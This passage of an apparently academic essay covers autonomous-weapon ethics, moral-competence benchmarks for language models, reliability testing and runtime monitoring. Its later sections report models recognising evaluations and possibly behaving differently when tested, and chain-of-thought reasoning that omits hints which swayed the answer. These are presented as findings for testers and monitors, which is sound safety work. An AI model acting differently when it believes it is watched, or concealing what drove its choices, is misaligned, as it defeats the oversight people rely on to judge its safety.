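Heller, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls his negative emotions and does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that real people under fire do none of this reliably. They notice what confirms their expectations, give too much weight to the first figure they hear and are overconfident, and training does little to correct these biases in complex situations. Heller also thinks compassion is overrated as a safeguard, because it is irrelevant to whether an attack complies with the laws of war, it can lead to bad outcomes as well as good ones, and soldiers who can feel it can also feel rage. He concludes that machines will in time comply with these laws better than soldiers ever have.

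The *Vincennes* supports his view of people, because its crew understood what a missile does and still made their mistake. His view of machines is easier to doubt. He holds that central tasks, such as identifying combatants and recognising surrender, involve "little more than object recognition". The computer that reported an anti-radiation missile in 2003 had recognised an object of roughly the right speed and course, but the object was a Tornado jet returning to base.

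Heller also answers the claim that only a being with moral judgement should decide to kill. He argues that machines do not decide but carry out targeting rules, so when one kills, the people who determined what it would attack made the real decision. If so, those people may have had the right reasons, and the objection of Purves and colleagues is weaker. But Heller accepts that nobody can know in advance every target such a weapon will engage. The engineer who set the checkpoint gun's threshold at 0.95 had thought about innocent people in general, not about this family. Purves and colleagues also insist that an autonomous weapon is not inert, since its whole purpose is to discriminate between targets on its own.

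The objection he finds most persuasive is that machines make war easier to start, because fewer of a country's own soldiers die in it. He thinks critics understate this problem, since weapons that spared more civilians would remove another reason to avoid war.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, replied to Heller in the same journal. They deny that any serious critic relies on soldiers being good. They argue that the laws of war were made for flawed human beings and presuppose someone who can understand the act of killing and take responsibility for it. Heller had mentioned "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who does this may know nothing about his targets but still understands what it means to kill a human being. This is a fair reply to Heller's comparison,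 but it requires only that someone who understands killing be in control, not that they make a fresh decision about each person, as Heyns demanded.

They also accuse Heller of making an unfair comparison of his own, between soldiers as they are and machines as he expects them to become. Existing systems often learn from poor or incomplete data and work best on narrow tasks. In the American programme Project Maven, which uses AI to nominate targets, a person still approves each one, but Schwarz and Renic cite an account of operators approving as many as 80 in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. This is a serious criticism of Maven, but it also suggests that requiring a person's approval does not guarantee the consideration that Heyns wanted. Heller agrees with his critics on this point, and would prefer people to certify a weapon before its use instead of supervising each attack.

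Part of Schwarz and Renic's reply is that a machine cannot understand what killing means, so it makes no sense to judge machines and people by the same standard of effectiveness. They mostly assert this inability rather than argue for it. If effectiveness is the wrong standard, this part of their case does not depend on the poor data or the 45 seconds, and it would apply equally to a flawless weapon. Heller thinks it perverse to reject a weapon on such grounds even if it would save civilians. Counting deaths cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the number of deaths should decide it.

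### Moral performance and moral competence

Language models have made part of the dispute testable because they can state reasons as well as make choices. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (producing morally acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). They identify three difficulties in testing for competence: a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it (the "facsimile problem"), moral decisions depend on many considerations, and people around the world disagree about how to weigh those considerations.

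They recommend adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, alongside tests that look for signs of competence. An adversarial test might take a familiar dilemma and change the fact that made it a dilemma. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, a young mother and an old man, but the mother has signed a valid refusal of ventilation. A model that replies with a careful essay on age and fairness has matched the case to a familiar type and missed that her refusal settles who gets the ventilator.

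The philosopher Joshua May co-wrote the article, and his university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives organ allocation as an example of a decision for which competence would matter. It also quotes the article's claim that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Haas and colleagues thus value the right reasons partly because knowing them helps people predict what a system will do. A model that spares a family because it has detected a family should also spare the next one, even if that family arrives in a van at night. Purves and colleagues think the reasons matter even when nobody doubts what the machine will do.

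### Finding the morally relevant facts

Many ethics tests for language models check only the model's verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that they should pay more attention to its reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem: the stories in these tests usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that show what is at stake, so the model doesn't have to work out what matters, which is the most difficult part.

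Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of ordinary people about twelve published stories. Each had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 assessors compared pairs of answers. The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories and 586 new assessors. The researchers removed the morally loaded language from these stories, buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and added answers from professional philosophers to the comparison.

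They report the results as a number β for each model, from which one can work out the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to an ordinary person's:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)

This table converts their figures for picking out the relevant features. At 50 per cent, the model and the person would be equally good.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
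|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks with the published stories. With the new stories, three models did worse at picking out what mattered, and two of them, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing it. The differences are modest, since even Claude's answer would beat a person's in about four comparisons out of ten.

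The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers selected the best of several for each story. All six models are well behind current ones. The new stories differed from the published ones in more than irrelevant details, and GPT-4o, one of the models under test, had helped to rewrite them. The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any task. Perhaps they have no special moral skill, or perhaps the assessors, who were members of the public, could not recognise it, in which case their judgement of the models is uncertain too.

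Still, the result agrees with Shang and colleagues' finding that agents acted unsafely mostly when they had failed to recognise a risk. In an emergency, a system has to pick out the important facts itself. A model that reasons well about a patient's refusal of treatment when the question mentions it may overlook the same refusal on page six of her notes.

### Writing the marking scheme

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each one, listing the criteria for marking an answer. Even strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, June 2026) challenged the pessimistic interpretation of that result. Lazar had also worked on both studies that found fault with existing tests.

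Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything a good answer might mention, while a model answering a question selects a few points and develops them. They therefore had models write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics captured 83.6 per cent of the content of the human rubrics, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89.0 per cent. Considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' by more than two to one, though much of the surplus was advice about how to reason or present an answer.

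Zhu and Lazar also ran four small models, which captured 81.2 to 86.2 per cent. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 81.2, although its ordinary answers met 54.4 per cent of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the necessary moral knowledge. These scores could equally mean that the test is easy. Most dilemmas involve honesty, harm and somebody's right to choose, so a long enough list will include most of what a philosopher thought of. The test mainly counts what a list contains, but a soldier or a triage nurse has to know which item matters now.

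They also looked for faults in the philosophers' rubrics. GPT-5.4 judged many criteria too specific by the benchmark's own standard and proposed changes. After a second model had checked these, 44 per cent of the criteria had new wording, and the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably too demanding, for instance because they combined several requirements. But more general criteria are easier to meet, and under the new ones Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, barely above the 89.0 scored by Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model.

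Zhu and Lazar give a good argument that *MoReBench* doesn't show that models reason badly about ethics, but their argument that models reason well is weaker. They did not repeat the experiment with irrelevant details. They acknowledge that a model might do well on their task but fail when it has to work out for itself what matters, and that their results do not settle whether it judges for the right sort of reasons.

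### Reasons that do not fit the choice

If a model acted on its stated reasons, those reasons should at least fit its choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested this with 13 models and six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. The researchers used other models to assign each answer to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles.

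Of the models' more than 600 answers, 86 per cent belonged to the two highest stages of moral reasoning, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. The models' choices mostly matched their reasons, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of lower stages. The researchers suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds.

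The suspicion is plausible because raters reward answers that sound principled, but the evidence for it is mixed. Models unsurprisingly differ from the general population, since much of their training text about these dilemmas comes from people who write about ethics. The mismatch is also harder to measure than it appears. Kohlberg's stages classify justifications, and two people at the same stage can choose differently. Someone may refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of a principled belief that others need it just as much, so the theory does not clearly support calling the refusal itself a low-stage choice.

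Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoided having to interpret reasons by recording only what nine models did when put in charge of three simulated tasks. In one task, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions require it to wait for approval. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each situation with the same facts in different words. They also raised the stakes in five steps, which at the chemical plant ran from a contained leak to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a school. They ran each combination 100 times.

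Rewording alone changed how often eight of the nine models took a given action by more than 50 percentage points on at least one level of one task. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the worst cases, and a model that did badly in one task often did well in another. Raising the stakes had a more sensible effect. In the chemical plant, the models whose behaviour changed intervened more often as the damage grew.

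Libert and colleagues tested only three scripted situations with two options each, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. They also chose cases in which either action was defensible, and they did not test people for comparison. People's choices change with wording too, as Heller would point out. But if the wording of the report changes the choice, the choice cannot depend only on how many people the leak would poison.

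### Which findings bear on the right-reasons argument

Purves and colleagues claim that a machine's choices would lack something even if it always chose correctly, so no score can refute them. A model that wrote a better rubric than every philosopher would only come closer to the machine they describe. Bad results do not support the claim either, because a model that overlooks the relevant facts, or gives reasons that do not fit its choices, fails in ways that their perfect machine would not.

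But their argument also relies on the premise that machines cannot treat anything as a reason. If having a reason requires consciously experiencing a consideration as important, none of these experiments can detect that experience. If it is enough that a danger to life changes what the system does, in the right direction and because it is a danger to life, the experiments are relevant and their results are mixed. A fact that a model has failed to pick out cannot be its reason for acting, so Kilov and colleagues' second experiment bears on this. In the chemical plant, some models responded to the extent of the harm, as one would expect if the harm was a reason for them, but wording also influenced the choice.

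The mismatch reported by Kasat and colleagues is weaker evidence, even on this less demanding account, because they compared models' statements with their choices without establishing what caused the choices. In a better experiment, modelled on the work on Othello, researchers would look for the internal state that represents the danger to the people in the vehicle, alter it while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged, and see whether the decision to fire changed. Chen and colleagues did something similar with rules instead of deaths, and found that the state behind a model's verdict had little effect on its later choice. If a state representing danger to life turned out to control the choice across many scenes, it would be hard to argue that the danger played no part in the machine's reasons, though Purves and colleagues could still say that the machine did not care.

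The codifiability argument is easier to test, because it predicts that machines will fail at something. Three of the six models in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment were not clearly worse than people at finding the morally relevant facts in unfamiliar stories, though nobody had written rules telling them how. Twelve stories about personal dilemmas are not enough to refute the argument, but the result is some evidence against the view that such judgement is beyond machines in principle.

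None of this affects the argument from dignity. Someone who believes she is owed another person's consideration before she is killed will not change her mind because a model captured 89 per cent of a rubric. The studies also cannot settle the dispute between Heller and his critics over how machines and soldiers compare. That would require knowing how often each kills people it should have spared, in similar conditions, and these experiments involved neither soldiers nor weapons.

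## Can testing before deployment show that a system understands?

To learn whether a weapon kills fewer people by mistake than soldiers do, testers have to estimate how often it makes such mistakes, preferably before an army uses it. The obvious method is to run the weapon many times and count its mistakes. This works well for common errors, but rare ones can require an impossible number of runs, and even a perfect score may come from a shortcut rather than understanding.

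### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers who see no failures can set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for p, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

If a machine makes no mistakes in a series of independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. An autonomous gun that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could therefore still go wrong once in every hundred. To show with the same confidence that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

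Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic version of this argument. They considered a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one.

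Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Testers could repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. For one program from an earlier experiment, they calculated that finding the last fault that mattered would take about 340,000 years. Alternatively, several teams could write the program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million inputs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Voting neural networks could have the same problem, since networks trained on the same data may learn the same shortcuts.

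Engineers disagree about how much of reliability testing this rules out. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can usefully quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels. Both positions are compatible with that of Butler and Finelli, who also accepted that testing can establish modest reliability.

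### What 271 million miles can establish

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In the United States, crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse.

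At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, with an operator behind the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) that its cars had passed a million miles with nobody driving. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58.

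Waymo chose the method of comparison, but independent research also suggests that its cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the American car insurers' research institute, which covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the same study found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes overall, though in Austin the cars had a slightly higher crash rate than people.

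These figures are good evidence about injuries, but not yet about deaths. The total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and it includes at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of who caused the crash. With one death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

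Fleet data also arrive too late to justify the first release. Waymo describes its crash record as validation after deployment and uses other evidence to decide whether new software is ready. The same problem recurs with each update, because miles driven with the old software are evidence about the new software only if the update has not introduced a fault. An average over all driving can hide a weakness in one situation. For example, Waymo's crash record covers the same fleet whose cars passed stopped school buses in Austin.

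Simulation can help before release. The rate at which a car fails in a certain situation is

P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van once in every million miles, and the car would hit the child one time in a hundred. On the road, this would cause one collision per 100 million miles, and testers would need 300 million miles without a collision to show that the rate was no higher. In a simulator, they could stage the situation 300 times in an afternoon. Waymo also compares how well its cars avoid collisions with how well a simulated driver does who is sober and watching the hazard, which is a more demanding standard than the average motorist.

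But the simulator measures only the second factor, and only if its child, van and sensors behave realistically. Someone must first think of the situation, then estimate from other sources how often it occurs. Uber's engineers could have simulated the Tempe crash in advance, but they do not seem to have thought of such cases.

### High scores from the wrong features

Testing a network on data held back from training exposes one that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut that works equally well on both sets of data.

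Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

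About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A program that considered only which institution an X-ray came from would have scored 0.861 on the combined data. Networks could identify the institution almost perfectly, so they could have used this shortcut. The X-rays held back for testing had the same difference between institutions, so using the shortcut would have raised a network's test score.

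DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar fault in networks for detecting COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, researchers often got X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The networks did almost perfectly on held-back X-rays from the same collections and much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used another network to alter X-rays to make them look more or less like those of infected patients. It altered the lungs, but also the text at the edge of the picture and the position of the patient's shoulders.

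Testing at a new hospital is a good precaution, but a shortcut may work there too, as the rule about asthma patients probably would have.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can also check more directly what the machine's answer depends on. In a counterfactual test, they change only a fact that should alter the answer, for example by adding a shadow on one lung to an X-ray of a healthy chest. In Pearl's terms, this is an intervention on the machine's input rather than a counterfactual. In an invariance test, they change only something irrelevant, such as the letters at the edge of the X-ray, and the answer should stay the same.

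Neither test is enough alone. A program that calls every chest diseased passes all the invariance tests, and one that reacts to any change can pass many of the counterfactual tests. Testers therefore have to apply both to the same starting case and count a success only if all the answers are right. They also have to know which details should affect the answer, which is easy for letters on an X-ray but harder for an unusual emergency.

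Testers can also test the same knowledge in another form. People who can recognise a correct diagnosis in a list can usually reject four wrong ones, but a program that has learned which answers tend to go with which questions may not be able to. The models that defined rhyme schemes correctly and then broke them ("potemkin" understanding) failed a test of this kind.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried the idea on 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, replacing each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, writing out their reasoning first.

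| Model | Correct on original questions | Correct on altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason in long chains of thought, lost the least.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned about the patient should do equally well on both versions. This is too strict, because rejecting every listed answer requires more confidence than choosing the best one. The study also did not test how many doctors would do worse on the changed version. A model may also have the medical knowledge but tend to avoid choosing "none". *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* found this tendency in somewhat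 newer models. When the right category for a bladder image was "none of the above", Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o chose it at most 27.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 chose it 45.5 per cent of the time, and 63.6 per cent after seeing worked examples. The improvement suggests that some of o3's failures came from the form of the question. However, the percentages suggest there were only about 22 such images, so the differences could partly be luck.

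*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. Pan and colleagues first told 16 models that more than one answer could be correct, instead of the usual instruction that only one is. The median score fell from 86 to 80 per cent, but three models lost more than a third of their score. Pan and colleagues then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had an automatic attacker rewrite them. The attacker could reverse the question, add wrong options, or insert distracting stories, misleading hints and physiologically impossible details. After each answer it could try another change, for up to five rounds. It overturned a median of 94 per cent of the correct answers, and 69 per cent for o4-mini, the most robust model. Attacks on the six strongest models using open-ended health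 questions succeeded about 76 per cent of the time.

These figures do not estimate how often a doctor would get a wrong answer, because repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If a model failed on 40 per cent of altered questions, an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>). The study does show that changes like these can usually turn a model's correct exam answer into a wrong one. Some of them occur in practice, as when patients tell distracting stories or nurses enter impossible values by mistake.

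The models in both exam studies are now old. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a more recent study, by Rao and colleagues at Harvard, in which models named the final diagnosis accurately but did worse at listing the conditions a patient might have. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* reports that the study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 standard cases. Developers have since released stronger models, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. In an emergency, the list often matters more than the final diagnosis, because whoever sends the ambulance has to act while several conditions are still possible.

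### When a model recognises the test

Testers often evaluate language-model agents in a simulated workplace, and the choice of simulation can determine which model looks safe. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked 12 models on each of four safety tests. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement was 0.10, while four random rankings would average about 0.25. The tests covered different dangers, such as harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents, so their rankings could differ without any test being wrong. For example, a model that refuses to help a criminal may still follow hidden instructions. No single score from these tests could therefore serve as a general measure of safety. In a review of 40 such tests, Li and colleagues also found that the realism of the environment systematically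 affects how safe agents appear.

Tests need to be realistic partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A system can adapt to tests without being cunning. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote this rule, but a language model could learn a similar one from training, because developers reward good behaviour in situations that often look artificial.

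The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. This count misses cases where a model detects the test but doesn't write that down. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13 per cent of the conversations from its automated audits. The rate depends on both the model and how artificial the scenario looks. In Lynch and colleagues' research-project simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro made such remarks in more than half of its runs.

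In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) instead showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. On the scale Zech and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This measures whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but the model may never consider the question while working. Researchers can also look for an internal state that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. This method comes closest to showing that recognizing a test affects what the model does, but suppressing the state may also disturb other things.

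Evaluation awareness weakens the rule of 3/n because that rule assumes the machine fails at the same rate in testing as in use. Suppose a model makes no dangerous choice in 3,000 trials, which would normally put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it believed 2,700 of the trials were tests, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it believes lives are at stake, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 1 in 100. Testers also do not know which 300 these are. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound slowly, since the model would believe nine out of ten were tests.

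A model may behave better or worse when it recognises that it is being tested, so testers can't correct its score for evaluation awareness unless they know the direction and size of the effect.

### A test plan for an ambulance-triage model

Suppose an ambulance service wants to use a language model to decide which callers get help first. The model reads the call-taker's notes, assigns one of four priorities, and forecasts what will probably happen to the patient if an ambulance takes 8, 20 or 40 minutes, so testers can check its predictions as well as its choices. The service decides in advance that the model must give a low priority to fewer than 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls.

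In some ways this system is easy to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a machine that gets only one input a day could meet even their one-in-a-billion standard after 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The service doesn't need to be nearly that reliable, and it can replay years of old calls in a few days. Checking whether each answer is right is the slow part, as Butler and Finelli warned.

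| Test | Example | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Old calls from other services | 150,000 calls, 3,000 of them life-threatening | No life-threatening call gets a low priority |
| Change what should matter | "Breathing normally" becomes "making a snoring noise now and then" | Priority rises |
| Change what should not | The caller swears, or apologises for ringing | Priority stays the same |
| Ask in another form | Which of two callers should get the last ambulance? | Answer fits the two priorities |
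| Change the delay | A closed bridge adds 25 minutes | Forecast worsens for a stroke, but hardly for a sprained wrist |
| Silent trial | Live calls, while human dispatchers decide | Errors are no more common than on old calls |

The size of the first test follows from the rule of 3/n. If one call in 50 is life-threatening, the service needs 150,000 calls to get 3,000 life-threatening ones. If the model misses one of these and the testers repair it, they need new calls for the next test, because the repair might only have taught it that case. If they decide beforehand to allow one miss, they need about 4,700 life-threatening calls. They should also examine small groups separately. Finding no misses in 300 life-threatening calls made through an interpreter shows only that the model misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those.

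The calls also need the right labels. If testers use the priorities that earlier dispatchers chose, a perfect score shows only that the model agrees with those dispatchers. What the ambulance crew found on arrival is better evidence, although a patient may have been in danger during the call and improved before the crew came. Survival is a poor label, because a patient who recovered after being treated within six minutes may look as if they could have waited.

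The snoring noise in the paired calls is a useful change because an occasional snore or gasp can be a sign of cardiac arrest, although a caller may mistake it for breathing. A model that has learned to associate "not breathing" with the highest priority may miss the arrest. Testers should write many versions, have paramedics check them, and keep them secret until the test. They should take similar care with the irrelevant changes. The caller's address, for example, should not affect the model's estimate of how ill the patient is, but it does affect how long the ambulance will take.

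The test with the bridge comes closest to measuring predictive understanding, because the model must predict what would follow from different actions. It is also the hardest to mark, since the service can't delay ambulances at random to see how many more patients die. It can instead compare the model's forecasts with the outcomes of past calls where a breakdown or a flooded road caused the delay. These causes have little to do with how ill the patient was. Such cases are rare, so they will expose only large errors. The testers should then check that the priorities follow from the forecasts, because Zhao and colleagues' agent with the kettle had an accurate warning and poured anyway.

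The silent trial reduces evaluation awareness, because the calls are real and arrive in the same format as in deployment. The testers should still search the chain of thought for remarks about tests and compare the model's choices with and without such remarks. They should not tell the model that dispatchers will ignore its answers.

If the model passed every test, the service could say with 95 per cent confidence that this version misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls of the kinds it was tested on. The results on the paired calls would make it unlikely that the model relied on the shortcuts the testers had checked for. A look-up table could pass a small set of paired calls but would be very unlikely to pass a large set of new ones. Good forecasts would be evidence of predictive understanding about delay and illness, and stronger evidence if the model also did well on combinations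 its developers had not expected.

Passing the test would provide little evidence about whether the model grasps why a death matters. A model that treats the patient's danger as a reason to hurry could give the same answers throughout as one that has only learned which priorities developers reward. Passing would also provide no evidence about whether the model has felt understanding.

A good test result would also be weak evidence of how the model would perform in a disaster. If a factory leaks chlorine, forty people may ring within ten minutes with the same cough. Their calls are not independent, so a model that mistakes one caller's cough for a cold may well make the same mistake with all of them. Using the model could also change what callers say. Once people learn that saying "chest pain" brings an ambulance sooner, more of them will say it, and the relation between words and illness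 will no longer be the one the model was tested on.

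## What can be checked while the system is running?

While the model is in use, the ambulance service can check each call by reading the model's reasoning, monitoring the network's internal states, looking for calls unlike those in the tests, and having a dispatcher supervise the results. These checks may catch errors that testing missed. But testers can usually compare an answer with what happened to the patient, while someone checking a live call doesn't yet know the right answer and may have only seconds to act.

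### Does the written reasoning report what drove the answer?

A chain of thought is attractive to check because it is written in plain language before the system acts. Its value depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that led to the answer.

Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models followed such hints, including the supposed opinion of an expert, without mentioning them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time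 and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge it. Acknowledgement was most common when the hint came from a stolen answer key (79.4 per cent) and least common when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before (35.5 per cent).

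These figures do not show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his grading more lenient. A second method of grading the same chains raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but every model left out some of what had influenced it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning chains contained words related to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A dispatcher who sees only the recommendation and not the reasoning would miss most of these mentions.

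*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable, because every explanation leaves something out. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option, and the reasons it then writes down might be the ones that persuaded it. But in a safety check, the omitted factor may be the important one. Suppose a triage model gives a caller a lower priority because the call-taker noted that he sounded drunk, but writes only about his symptoms. A dispatcher could agree with everything it wrote and not learn that the note had lowered the caller's priority.

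OpenAI found something similar in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader can infer less about its behaviour from what it writes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, that leave out evidence a monitor needs. Much of the gap disappears when the chains are longer. The gap remained in one health test, where adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

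OpenAI also reports that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so a short chain of reasoning is poor evidence that a model has failed to consider the consequences. The decline means that people have less to read when they want to know why the model did something. It is not a sign that the model's behaviour has become worse, since Astra follows safety restrictions better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests.

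### Explanations that the car does not follow

Some driving models take in camera images, write a sentence about what the car should do, and then produce a path for it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the path depends on the sentence. The researchers left the images alone and changed the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how much further the path moved than it did after a harmless rewording, and compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras.

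In Alpamayo-1.5, the most responsive of the four models, reversing the decision had 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two others, AutoVLA and ORION, hardly responded to the meaning of the text. Changing its meaning had about 3 per cent of the camera effect on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16 per cent.

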